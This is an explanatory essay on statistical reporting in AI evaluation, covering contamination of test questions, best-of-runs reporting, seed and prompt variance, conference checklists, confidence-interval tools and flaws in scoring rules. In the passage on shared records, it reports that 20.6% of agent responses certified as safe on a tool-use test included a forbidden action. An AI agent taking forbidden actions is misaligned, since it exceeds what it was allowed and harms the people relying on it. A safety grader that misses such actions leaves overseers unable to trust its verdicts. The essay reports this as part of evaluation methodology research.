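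A model may also have seen the test questions during training. In 2024, Hugh Zhang and colleagues wrote new school mathematics problems to match the GSM8K test. Some model families did noticeably worse on the new problems, while the leading models of the time did about equally well on both sets. Reusing old questions increases this risk, and Bean and colleagues found that 38.2% of the benchmarks they reviewed took data from earlier benchmarks or human exams. Some companies now disclose what they know about test questions in their training data. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found more information on this in Anthropic's report than in the OpenAI and Google reports it reviewed, although outsiders could not reproduce several of Anthropic's strongest results.

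Selective reporting has a similar effect. If a score varies between runs with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the average. The choice of prompt can matter far more. *Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026) cites a gap of up to 24.6 points on MMLU between the best and worst prompt templates for the same model. Its audit of 50 popular code repositories for training and testing models and agents found none that reported the number of failed or skipped runs beside the main score. If an agent completes 60 of 100 tasks, fails 20 and crashes on 20, its success rate is 60%, but leaving out the crashes raises it to 75%.

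A training method can also seem better because of a lucky random seed, which sets a model's starting parameters and the order of its training data. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) retrained a model, changing only the seed, and found that its scores varied roughly twice as much as the usual error bar suggested. Suppose the sampling error is 1 point and retraining adds a standard deviation of 2 points. Two equally good methods, each used to train one model and tested on separate questions, would then typically score about 3 points apart. Resampling the test questions would not reveal the variation from retraining, because it uses only one trained model for each method.

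### Checklists, software and shared data

Conferences have tried to improve reporting. The checklist for papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, includes a question on whether a paper reports suitable error bars or other information about statistical significance. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) reproduces the guidelines, which require this information at least for the experiments behind a paper's main claims. In its own checklist answer, the paper explains that its ± values are standard deviations across training runs, and labels an experiment with only two seeds as descriptive.

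A checklist mainly requires authors to answer its questions. *LLMs Know More Than Words* (2025) answers "no" to whether it states the number of runs behind each result, and "yes" to whether it uses appropriate statistical tests. Disclosing the omission helps readers who look for it, but they still don't know how many runs there were.

Calculating confidence intervals no longer takes much work. Chandrahas wrote evalci, which takes a table of question-by-question results and produces an interval and a paired significance test with one command. It reads the output of two popular evaluation programs and runs on a laptop. Card and colleagues had already released free tools for planning how large a test should be. The remaining obstacle is often missing data, since many developers publish only totals rather than results for each question.

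Sharing full records also lets other researchers find things the original authors did not look for. Masters and colleagues reanalysed the public records of a test of how safely agents use tools, and found that 20.6% of the responses certified as safe included a forbidden action. Reuel and colleagues drew on Every Eval Ever, a shared repository of test results with a common format for both overall scores and results on individual questions.

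### Whether large differences need statistics

Some researchers would argue that formal statistics matter little when differences are large, and they are often right when the question is whether chance explains the difference. In *Beyond Scalar Scores* (2026), which compares ways to grade radiology reports, most average scores had a margin of error of 3 to 5 points. The gaps between simple word-matching methods and the best language-model graders were much too large for chance to explain, but the best graders were too close to rank. In Chandrahas's MMLU ranking, the three gaps that were not significant were also the smallest, at 1.3 points or less.

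But a large difference can also come from a flaw in the test. Masters and colleagues cite LLaMA-65B, which scored 63.7% on MMLU with one evaluation program and 48.8% with another. The model was the same, but the programs used different prompts and different rules for extracting answers. If we treat the scores as independent samples, the standard error of their difference is about 0.6 points, so the gap is about 25 standard errors. A significance test would show that the scores differ, but someone who thought they came from two models would wrongly conclude that one was far better.

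The same applies to perplexity's AUROC of 0.852 with word-overlap labels. With 3,610 answers, its 95% interval runs from about 0.83 to 0.87, far above the 0.584 obtained with the judge's labels. The interval shows how much the result would vary if the questions changed but the faulty labelling method stayed the same. Leaked questions have a similar effect. If a model has memorised 200 of 1,000 test questions and errs on 20% of the rest, it appears to err on 16%, with an interval from 13.7% to 18.3% that excludes the 20% error rate on new questions.

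To find such flaws, researchers must change one part of the test and keep the rest the same. For detectors, they can replace the grader or add a trivial baseline such as answer length. For models, they can write new questions or apply different scoring rules to saved answers. When Masters and colleagues re-scored saved outputs, changing only the scoring rule moved results by up to 20.9 points. On one test of agents that use tools, the change reversed the ranking of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.
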